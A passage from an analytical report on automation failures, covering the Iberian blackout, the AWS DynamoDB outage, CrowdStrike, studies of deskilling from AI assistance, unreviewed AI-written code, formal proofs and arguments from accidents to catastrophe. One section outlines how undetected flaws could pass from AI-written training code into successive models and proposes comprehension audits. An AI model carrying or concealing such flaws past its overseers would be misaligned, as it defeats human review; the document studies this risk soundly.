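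That division is sensible, but more automatic control brings its own risks. The converters behind the first oscillation were automatic, and their instability affected the whole peninsula. If many reactors connected at the same voltage, they could lower it too far, disconnect again and start another swing. Engineers can avoid this by staggering the thresholds and adding delays, but they have to test how the devices behave together. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* likewise stresses the need to model voltage properly when planning and operating a grid, and to know what small generators are doing.

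People remained essential for restarting the grid. Portugal's was fully restored at 12:22 a.m. the next day and Spain's at about 4:00 a.m. Operators drew power from France and Morocco, and also tried to restore separate areas using black-start plants, which can start without outside electricity. Several of these attempts failed, including in Galicia and Andalucía, and operators had to restore those areas from neighbouring ones. Some plants were hard to start, telephone systems stopped working, and solar generation that nobody could control upset the balance in small, fragile parts of the grid.

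Few of the operators had ever restarted a national grid, so these difficulties do not show that automation had eroded their skill. Because the grid was so reliable, they would have had little practice whether machines or people had been running it. The panel wants plants to carry out realistic black-start tests every three years, and the companies involved to train together at least as often. It is uncertain how well exercises would prepare staff for a real restart, but without them staff would get practice only after another blackout had cut power to millions of people.

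## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had to restart a system that almost never stops. Shortly before midnight Pacific time the previous night, a fault in an automated program had cut off one of the company's main databases. The engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and repaired the fault in under three hours, but other services needed almost twelve more hours to recover.

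### One region in Virginia

AWS rents out computing power and storage, so companies such as Snapchat and McDonald's can run their websites without owning the machines. It groups its data centres into regions, each in one part of a country, and divides every region into zones that are meant to fail independently. Riddle and O'Brien (2025) report in *‘The reality is it’s all very concentrated’* that AWS has over 41 per cent of the market. Its oldest and largest region, US-East-1 in Northern Virginia, has well over 100 data centres.

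Customers can spread their work over several regions, but running a second copy costs money, and many rely on Virginia alone. Doug Madory of Kentik, a network-monitoring firm, told Riddle and O'Brien that many AWS customers use US-East-1 no matter where they are. AWS knew that its own services there depended on one another. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier failure of the same database, in the same part of the country, that also disrupted other services.

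### How an old plan erased the addresses

The database, DynamoDB, serves both customers and many of AWS's own services. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which works like a phone book, turning names into numeric addresses (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025). DynamoDB's addresses lead to load balancers, which spread requests across many servers. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB in each region and updates them constantly as equipment fails or new capacity arrives.

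AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two programs that manage DynamoDB's DNS records. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers to use and the share of traffic each should receive. The DNS Enactor applies the plan. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in different zones, so the others can continue if one fails.

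Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through a list of DNS names. On the night of 19 October, this went wrong in four steps:

1. One Enactor had to retry several updates and fell far behind.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them to every name.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
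4. The fast Enactor ran a routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every address under DynamoDB's main name in the region disappeared.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a new plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

This was a race condition, the type of fault that disabled FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003. The extra Enactors protected AWS against the loss of one, but they also made the race possible. This illustrates Perrow's point that a safeguard is one more part that can fail. A rule against deleting the plan in use would probably have prevented the outage, though it would have left some outdated addresses in place for a while.

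### Why the repair did not end the outage

EC2, which rents out virtual servers, was among the services that lost contact with DynamoDB. EC2's managing programs check in with each physical machine every few minutes to keep a lease on it, and these checks need DynamoDB. During the outage, the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running kept working, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

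When DynamoDB came back, the managers tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The work took so long that requests timed out and joined the queue again, a state that AWS calls "congestive collapse". For example, if a manager handled 100 requests a minute and each request expired after ten minutes, new requests would expire before their turn once the queue was longer than 1,000. The manager would then keep processing expired requests, and the queue would never clear.

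AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted selected managers, which emptied the queues.

| Pacific time | Time since the start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | 0 h | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 12:38 a.m. | 50 min | Engineers trace the outage to DNS |
| 2:25 a.m. | 2 h 37 min | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records |
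| 4:14 a.m. | 4 h 26 min | Engineers limit EC2 requests and begin restarts |
| 5:28 a.m. | 5 h 40 min | EC2 has leases on all its machines again |
| 9:36 a.m. | 9 h 48 min | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 1:50 p.m. | 14 h 2 min | EC2 recovers fully |
| 2:20 p.m. | 14 h 32 min | The outage ends, by AWS's count |

New virtual servers also need network settings, and the program that distributes them now had a backlog too. Some servers started without a working connection, so they failed the load balancers' automatic health checks although the servers themselves were sound. The results alternated between passing and failing, so equipment dropped out of service and came back. This overloaded the checking system, and an automatic failover then removed more capacity. Engineers stopped the process by switching the failover off. Like the relays that spread the 2003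 blackout, the failover had reacted to a condition that resembled the fault it was meant to handle.

### Duration and reach

AWS reported that the outage lasted about 14 and a half hours. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), which draws on independent network measurements, puts it at over 15 hours. Some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, waited until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October for service to be restored, more than 28 hours after the outage began.

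The number of people affected is much less certain. The outage-tracking website Downdetector received over 11 million complaints about more than 2,500 companies on the day itself (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). By the end of the year the count was over 17 million, according to TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025), which ranks the outage as the year's most disruptive. But Ara's *Digits and junk* (2025) points out that the figure includes only users frustrated enough to visit another website and complain. One person can also report several services. The counts are good evidence that the outage was exceptionally large, but not of how many people lost service.

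The failure also affected other regions. For an hour and a half, Redshift customers in every region could not run queries with one common type of login, because the software called a service in Virginia. DynamoDB customers who kept copies of their tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged.

### What AWS and its customers could see

AWS's engineers took 50 minutes to identify DNS as the source of the outage. Within days the company published an explanation of the race condition, far sooner than GE Energy found the one in FirstEnergy's alarm program. The consequences were harder to follow than the original fault. Almost two hours passed between DynamoDB's recovery and the remedy that worked for EC2. The engineers decided to switch off the failover nearly three hours after the first warning about load balancers. For them, step 1 of the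 general argument therefore applies mainly to the interactions between services.

Customers had less information than AWS's engineers and got it later. AWS first told them of "increased error rates" 23 minutes after the outage began and named DNS about 83 minutes after its engineers had identified it, according to the times in Engadget's *Amazon's AWS outage on October 20 knocked services like Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite* (2025). Customers could not open support cases until 2:40 a.m. because a faulty subsystem was blocking legitimate users. The Nation's *AWS outage shakes digital world, sparks debate over cloud reliance* quotes another explanation, in which Amazon blamed a system that monitors load balancers. That accounts for a later stage of the outage but not its beginning. Better information would mainly have helped customers who had a second region ready and had to decide whether to switch.

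The outage is strong evidence for step 5, since one empty record disrupted one service after another. It also supports step 3, because the automation could not recover without human intervention. It fits step 4 poorly, because the engineers found the first fault quickly and proceeded carefully where they had no procedure. AWS's account shows no sign of lost skill, though a company has little reason to mention such a loss when describing its own failure.

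AWS calls the race condition the root cause. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise on patient safety, the physician Richard Cook rejects the idea that an accident has a single root cause, arguing that defences stop most single faults, so a catastrophe requires several, each necessary but not sufficient. The outage fits this description, because it would have been much shorter without EC2's dependence on DynamoDB and inability to recover from a mass expiry of leases. AWS still had good reason to fix the race condition first. Cook also warns that new technology which removes small, frequent failures may create rare, large ones, but he offers no figures for this. His claim about root causes is hard to disprove, because an investigator can always find another contributing condition.

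Amazon's fault spread from one service to the next, whereas the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 was a common-mode failure, in which millions of computers crashed because they had received the same file. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file made the company's security software look for a 21st value in a list of 20. Tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted anything in the 21st position. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages, but not files of this kind, and a trial on a few machines would very likely have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) states that the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. As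 at Amazon, recovery took far longer than the correction. Staff at first had to repair the crashed computers by hand, and about 99 per cent were back online after ten days.

### Practice at handling incidents

AWS's engineers had to improvise when EC2 failed to recover, and some practitioners doubt that future engineers will be able to. In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, Kalache (2026) argues that engineers develop their intuition by handling routine incidents, which AI tools are now taking over. Kalache predicts that most incidents will become shorter, but complex ones will take much longer to resolve. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) reports that practitioners raised the same concern in a discussion.

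Both articles apply Bainbridge's argument to software without measuring anyone's skill. They are also not independent of each other, because Kalache works for Rootly, which took part in the discussion organised by Uptime Labs. The two companies are partners in offering incident simulations, so they have a commercial interest in the remedy they recommend, though Bainbridge proposed the same one in 1983.

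Technology companies have mostly measured how much automation speeds up incident response. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) reports that giving Google engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause cut the average time to contain an incident by 10 per cent. AI-assembled dashboards cut it by about 44 per cent for the incidents they covered. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a cloud network where AI agents resolve over 90 per cent of well-understood failures without people, in minutes rather than hours. Unfamiliar failures still go to human experts. In three simulated investigations at Meta, an automated platform reduced the engineer's steps by a factor of 4 to 20 (*DrP*, 2025). These are all companies' evaluations of their own tools, and none tested how well the engineers would manage without that help.

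There is much less evidence about lost skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review, found only industry activity data and self-reports for software engineering, with "causal evidence pending". Routine work may not even be disappearing. In the yearly survey behind Catchpoint's *SRE Report* (2026), reliability engineers reported gradually less repetitive manual work between 2020 and 2024, then more in 2025. The amount of such work gives only a rough indication of how much practice engineers get at handling incidents. According to APMdigest, only 6 per cent of respondents had protected time for learning.

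Longer repair times alone would not show that engineers had become less skilled. Suppose a team handles 90 easy incidents that take half an hour each and 10 hard ones that take five hours each, for an average of 57 minutes. If AI takes over the easy ones, the team's average rises to five hours even though nobody has lost any skill. A fair test would be to give the same unfamiliar simulated outage to engineers who still handle routine incidents and to engineers who no longer do.

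*To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) surveyed developers, including 101 who answered about infrastructure and operations. About 41 per cent of that group wanted AI to help identify an incident's effects and possible causes, but respondents wanted people to approve any change to live systems. If engineers resemble the pilots in Casner's simulator study, whose hand-eye skills held up better than their thinking skills, this division of labour would give AI the diagnostic work that people most need to practise.

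Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills that cannot keep up with the scale of the system, and want engineers to design the limits within which AI agents work. That may be a better use of most engineers' time. However, when Google's agent cannot find the cause of an incident, it still hands the incident to a person, along with a record of what it has tried, so some engineers must still be able to diagnose the hardest cases.

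### Running the cloud by hand

Google's view is much stronger for everyday operation, because no team could do this work by hand. Suppose DynamoDB has 200,000 DNS records in a region, each changes once a day, and a person needs one minute per change. The work would take over 400 people working eight hours a day, for one database in one region. With one mistake in every 10,000 changes, they would still enter 20 wrong records a day.

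Manual work has caused large outages too. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* reports that in February 2017 an employee, following an established procedure to remove a few servers in the same Virginia region, entered part of the command incorrectly and removed far more. A simple automatic limit on how many servers one command could remove might have prevented that outage.

Incident reports, like crash reports, leave out the failures that automation prevents. Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, studied 189 incident reports that involved automation and found that people had to intervene in 75 per cent of them. This is good evidence that people are still needed once an incident is serious enough to report, but nobody outside the cloud companies knows what proportion of all faults need human intervention. If, for example, automation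 corrects 9,900 faults and another 100 become reported incidents, people are needed in 75 cases out of 10,000.

After the October outage, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. It did not propose managing the records by hand permanently. Its other changes include a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover and regular tests of the EC2 recovery process that had collapsed.

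## AI systems: lost skill, unread code and the argument for catastrophe

Researchers have tested how well doctors and programmers work alone after relying on AI, but cloud companies have not run such tests on their engineers. The evidence from doctors is mixed. Studies of programmers give clearer results, but mostly about skills they failed to acquire rather than skills they lost.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

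An endoscopist examines a patient's bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the camera's video and draw a box around anything suspicious. A common measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of their examinations that find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as an early signal. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients, the season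 or a longer trend could explain some or all of the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The team counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure is rougher than the Polish one because the doctor estimates the polyp's size and no laboratory confirms its type.

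| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the rise among inexperienced endoscopists while they had AI. Experienced endoscopists' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their odds before it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls below that interval, so a lasting loss that large is unlikely in the Norwegian group, though a smaller one is possible.

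The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other patients during the same months, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital planning to give up the software, but it is less reassuring if the software fails during a working day, because the doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones. AI also made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegians while they had it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case using it would have had little effect on their skills.

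### Programmers who learn with AI

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to work on two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test, about 15 per cent of the marks (the paper reports 17 per cent). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, a median of three compared with one, and probably learned by having to fix them alone. The AI group was not significantly faster on average.

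Results varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants left all the coding to it, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Seven asked it only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the keener ones may have chosen to ask about concepts. Still, the pattern resembles what Casner's team suspected about pilots, who may keep their thinking skills if they closely follow what the automation is doing.

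The experiment bears mainly on Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators, who never ran the plant by hand. It provides no evidence about experts who fall out of practice. It lasted only about an hour, and none of the participants needed Trio for their job.

Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts the main result but thinks people conclude too much from it. Around half of the AI group spent time retyping the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it. Excluding them, AI users were about 25 per cent faster. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o, already an old model at the time. Goedecke adds that people who learn less from each task may do more tasks. If they learn 75 per cent as much from each, they learn the same amount overall by completing a third more. But that assumes lessons from separate tasks add up, and a programmer who has never tracked down an error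 alone may not learn how by completing a larger number of easy tasks. Goedecke also suspects that nothing fully replaces working through code by hand.

Newer tools, which edit the code themselves, seem to have a similar effect. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some worked with an AI agent that changed their code directly, and the others with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent's users met more of the requirements but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When they had to extend that code without the agent, they did little better than the other group, although they started from a more complete game.

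Students who knew little about web programming used the agent to produce code as accurate as that of stronger students, but they understood it less well. An employer who judges people by their finished work would therefore not notice the gap in understanding until something went wrong. However, the participants were students doing a single small task, and professionals might take more care with code they have to maintain.

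*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning but only in small groups, while companies' records of AI use cover many people but do not measure learning. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale. For now, the evidence for step 2 is fairly good for people who learn a skill with AI and weak for experts who already have one.

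### How a trained network differs from a written program

People wrote every rule in the 737 MAX's MCAS and in Knight Capital's order router, so investigators could find the faulty rule and explain it. The AI systems now in wide use are neural networks, which produce their output by multiplying and adding huge quantities of stored numbers called weights. Engineers start with random weights, run the network on an example and measure how far its output is from the desired one. A procedure, rather than an engineer, then shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and the engineers repeat this over a vast number of examples.

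A hypothetical bank refuses any loan whose repayments would exceed 40 per cent of the applicant's income. Anyone can read that rule, object to it or change the 40 to 35. A network trained on the bank's past decisions might refuse nearly the same people, but the limit would exist only in the combined effect of many weights, which also affect other decisions. An engineer who adjusted a few of those weights to make the bank stricter about debt might also change the outcome for applicants with no debt.

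*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, who describe such behaviour as "neither expressed intentionally by designers in software program code nor legible (yet)". Burrell attributed this kind of opacity to scale and complexity.

Networks can also depend on patterns that people cannot perceive. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe image classifiers that give the wrong answer after a single pixel is changed. They report one explanation, by Ilyas and colleagues, that the classifiers use real patterns in the images that help them classify correctly but are invisible to humans. A person inspecting the picture therefore gets no warning that the network is about to fail. Engineers can train a network to avoid these patterns, but it then becomes less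 accurate.

Some researchers build programs that explain a neural network's decisions in words. Williams and Yampolskiy consider these useful but warn that a misleading explanation can be worse than a plain message that something has failed. They note that two conflicting pressure gauges added to the confusion at Three Mile Island.

Step 1 is therefore stronger for neural networks than for the automation in the earlier cases. Boeing could have explained MCAS to pilots in a paragraph, but the makers of a large network have no comparable explanation of how it works.

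### Code that nobody reads

Programmers can read the code that AI systems write, but it becomes opaque when there is more of it than anyone has time to read. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes 90 per cent of the company's code, and LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) gives the same figure in its account of Anthropic's stock-market filing. According to Bodkin and colleagues, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code.

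There are signs that some people do not read the code that AI writes for them, though a high share of AI-written code does not by itself show that people have stopped understanding it. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do this supervision without understanding the work. They quote an Anthropic employee who has "days where everything breaks and I don't understand why", and Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who admits to barely looking at raw code. Individual remarks cannot show how common this is.

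The most detailed evidence on how AI affects code review comes from a single company. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm asked its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the firm from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it goes into the product. Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level in the tenth month. AI tools probably caused much of the rise, but not necessarily all of it. The researchers could attribute a gain of about 1.5 times for an individual developer to AI.

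The number of pull requests grew faster than the number of people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against the view that unread code soon breaks. But the number of reversals rose. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reversals. The people who repair faults therefore have more work, even if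 each change is as safe as before.

Counting reversals also misses faults that nobody has noticed. Knight Capital's programmers broke the Power Peg function in 2005, and nobody found out until it cost the firm more than $460 million in 2012. The study ended less than a year after the mandate at the company it examined. He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly but do not rule out slower damage.

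Open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect, suggest a wider change. Bodkin and colleagues examined projects from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for the rest. Reviewers therefore wrote roughly as many comments as before, but on almost three times as much code. They did not necessarily understand less, since cleaner code may need fewer comments. People continued to formally review about 80 per cent of changes without signs of AI use.

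### Whether checking can replace intuition

The best reply to the worry about unread code is that people may not need a feel for how a program works if they can check that it does what it should. This is right for many purposes. Programmers have long relied on code they never read, since hardly anyone inspects the processor instructions that a compiler produces from their programs.

Testing is the usual way to check code, but it covers only the cases that somebody tries. Suppose a function should return the larger of two whole numbers, each stored in 32 bits. There are about 18 billion billion possible pairs, and a machine testing a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A mathematical proof can cover every pair with two cases. If the first number is at least as large as the second, the function returns the first. Otherwise, it returns the second. Either way, the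 result is at least as large as each input.

In a machine-checked proof, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from the rules. A wrong step fails the check whether a person or an AI wrote it, so people can have good reason to trust a result from an opaque AI system. Bodkin and colleagues go too far when they call approval without comprehension meaningless, since a checked proof is a sound reason to approve code that nobody has read.

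Until recently, proving claims about programs took too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI systems can now write such proofs, which reduces the work. For example, an AI system might prove that a program that does one thing at a time cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. If a bug makes the claim false, no proof can succeed until somebody fixes the bug.

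Such a proof is much stronger than any test result, but it covers only the property proved. A program proved free of memory errors can still give wrong answers. The restriction to programs that do one thing at a time also matters, because the faults that silenced FirstEnergy's alarms and erased Amazon's addresses appeared only when several processes acted at once. Engineers can also prove things about programs with several simultaneous processes, but they need a different proof. A proof about Knight's new code would not have helped on the eighth server either, because that server was running the old code.

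A more basic difficulty is that the specification, the exact statement of what the program should do, may be wrong. If the specification for the function above requires only an answer at least as large as each input, a function that always returns the largest number the computer can store will satisfy it, and the proof will be valid even though the function is useless. The specification should also have required the answer to equal one of the inputs. Such omissions are harder to spot in a large system. A proof that MCAS moved the stabiliser exactly as its designers intended could have been correct even though both crashes happened.

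Proofs are also hard to apply to neural networks, because they require an exact definition of the right behaviour, and nobody can write down, for example, which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

Checking therefore means that people need to understand the specification rather than the program. This helps a lot when the specification is a page long and the program has a million lines. It helps less when the hard part is knowing what could go wrong, because someone who has never run a system may not think of the conditions its specification should include.

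Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people to preserve their understanding of the work itself. Independent auditors would choose a piece of an AI company's research, and the people responsible would have to explain its design and behaviour without AI help. If they could not, the company would have to pause any release that depended on that research. Staff would not have to explain why a network behaves as it does, because nobody can yet do so. No published safety regime requires such audits, and a company in a close race with competitors has a reason to weaken them.

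### From more accidents to a catastrophe

Everything so far concerns the first two steps of the general argument. Writers who expect a catastrophe also need the later steps, and each of them relies on premises that Bainbridge and Perrow did not supply.

Williams and Yampolskiy apply Perrow's theory directly to AI, arguing that when it takes a larger role in a system, the system becomes more complex and its operators understand less of it, so system accidents become more common. Their example is the adaptive controller of the 1970s and 1980s, which kept adjusting its own estimates of how a plant behaved. It could work well for a long time, then suddenly make the plant swing back and forth, and then settle down again. During the calm period, too little varied to keep the estimates accurate, so they drifted until control failed. The swings then provided new data that corrected the estimates.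 The operators Bainbridge described similarly lost their knowledge of a plant when they stopped acting on it and seeing the result.

They also describe "practical drift", in which staff gradually depart from written procedures because the shortcuts save time and nothing goes wrong. Staff are then unable to coordinate closely when an emergency requires it. The reduction in human review in He's study could be an early case of this drift, though the company also changed its procedures openly.

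This argument gives reason to expect more accidents, but not larger ones. Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy discuss, objected that even the claim that accidents are inevitable is of little practical use without a timescale. The system may be retired before the accident happens. To conclude that there will be a catastrophe, one must also assume that people will give AI control of something that can kill very large numbers of people. Williams and Yampolskiy mention autonomous weapons, which they consider more dangerous in an accident because they kill even when they work correctly. They also held in 2021 that AI could do harm only through the power people directly gave it, but that this would change with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work. The predicted change is a premise about what such a system could do and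 would aim for, and accident theory does not support it.

Bodkin and colleagues describe a more specific route to catastrophe. If AI writes the code that trains the next AI model and nobody understands that code, a flaw could pass into the new model, where it might be impossible to detect. The new model would then help build its successor. To cause a catastrophe, the flaws would have to survive from one model to the next, escape every test, and affect a system powerful enough to do great harm. A company that discovers a flaw can retrain the model, but at a high cost, so finding flaws early is crucial. Nobody has shown that dangerous flaws accumulate in this way, but as people review less of the code, they are more likely to find flaws late.

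Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject any argument from accidents to existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, they argue that people knew beforehand about the hazards behind disasters such as Challenger and Bhopal, but organisational, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. They think talk of hypothetical future AI distracts from such failures in real systems.

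The history partly supports them. Boeing's engineers had asked about a faulty sensor, and FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before. These cases weaken the claim that disasters are unforeseeable, but not the claim that they could become very large. Companies that ignore known hazards in aircraft may also ignore them in more powerful systems. Kroll and colleagues give a good reason to fix present failures first, but their argument about priorities does not establish how likely a catastrophe is.

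They argue more convincingly that accidents can happen even when every part meets its specification. A high score on a safety test for an AI model therefore does not show that a hospital or power company using it will be safe. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) try to quantify this by adding a score, from just above 0 to 2, for how well the people, the organisation and the AI fit together. If the score multiplies the risk, even the worst organisation could only double it, and they offer no accident data to support that limit.

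### A world without an outside

David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) is about whole societies rather than single systems. It builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world gained much stronger means of preventing it. Bostrom mainly had particular dangerous inventions in mind, but Manheim argues that a certain kind of growing complexity makes societies fragile, and that this fragility could cause a collapse, perhaps even without such an invention.

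One mechanism is that firms keep the savings from removing spare capacity, while everyone shares the added risk. A global catastrophe would also require essential systems worldwide to depend on one another and failures to spread faster than people can isolate them. Recovery would have to depend on the same things that failed, and take longer than people can survive without them.

Recovery time can matter more than the size of the first failure. Suppose a town has ten days of food and clean water stored and needs electricity to get more. A 16-hour blackout is unpleasant, but if the same equipment takes 30 days to restart, the town runs out of food and water on the tenth day.

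So far, large failures have met only some of these conditions. Spain restarted its grid partly with power from its neighbours. Most Windows machines never received CrowdStrike's faulty file, and some DynamoDB customers had working copies in other regions. In each case, something outside the failure remained intact. These cases are evidence that the world is not yet as fragile as it would have to be for the argument to hold. But they do not show how people would recover if nothing outside the failure remained intact, and wider use of the same few AI models could make such a failure more likely.

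Dependence on others also protects people, because a region that loses its harvest can import food. Trade and shared networks reduce the damage from local failures but create a path for global ones, and which effect is larger is an empirical question. Another objection is that people learn from failures. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX, exchanges adopted better circuit breakers, and Amazon changed its DNS software. Such learning helps only if the first very large failure leaves enough people and equipment to make the repairs. Even a collapse that killed a great many people would be existential only if the survivors could never rebuild, and that claim needs further argument.

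### Nuclear warning

The argument for catastrophe needs fewer of these premises when it concerns nuclear weapons. One mistaken decision could start an irreversible war, even without global dependence or a long chain of failures. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so leaders who want to launch before it lands have only minutes to decide.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), tested Perrow's theory against the record of American nuclear weapons and found that it fitted better than the theory of high-reliability organisations. On 9 November 1979, for example, screens at the North American air defence command displayed a large Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles. Knight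 Capital's traders made a similar mistake with test data in 2011, which caused only a financial loss.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system gave a warning of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and that the system was new and could not be fully trusted. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably triggered the warning.

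Petrov reasoned about what an enemy would plausibly do and doubted the machine. People often cite his decision as proof that human intuition must stay in charge, but it was not intuition in Kahneman and Klein's sense, because nobody has practice with feedback in recognising nuclear attacks. Independent evidence, or a person willing to disbelieve the warning, protected the world in 1979 and 1983. Automation would remove that protection if it acted on warnings directly, and could weaken it if one AI system combined all the sensor data into a single confident assessment, leaving the officer with no independent evidence to check it against.

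No crisis has tested this fear about AI, and there are several arguments against it. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Better analysis of sensor data might also prevent false alarms such as the one in 1983. A country with submarines hidden at sea could retaliate after an attack, so it need not launch on a warning. This loosens the coupling between warning and launch, provided that the country's leaders believe they could still retaliate and are prepared to wait.

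No false alarm has led to a launch, which could mean that the safeguards are good or that the world has been lucky a few times. Sagan leaned towards luck. There have been too few serious false alarms to settle the question, and they can't be counted properly unless countries publish their own near misses.

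## What the cases share, and whether the general theory can be tested

None of the nine failures in the table shows all five steps of the general argument. A step counts as shown if it is clear from the records of the event, as absent if the records contain no sign of it, and as disputed if the evidence is mixed or the judgment depends on how the step is interpreted.

| Case | 1. Harder to follow | 2. Lost skill | 3. Unforeseen, needs people | 4. Late or bad response | 5. Failure spreads |
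|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Shown | Absent | Shown | Shown | Disputed |
| Ohio blackout, 2003 | Shown | Absent | Disputed | Shown | Shown |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Shown | Disputed | Disputed | Shown | Disputed |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Disputed | Absent | Disputed | Disputed | Shown |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Shown | Absent | Disputed | Shown | Shown |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Shown | Absent | Absent | Disputed | Disputed |
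| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Disputed | Absent | Disputed | Absent | Shown |
| Amazon outage, 2025 | Shown | Absent | Shown | Absent | Shown |
| Waymo stoppage, 2025 | Disputed | Absent | Disputed | Absent | Shown |

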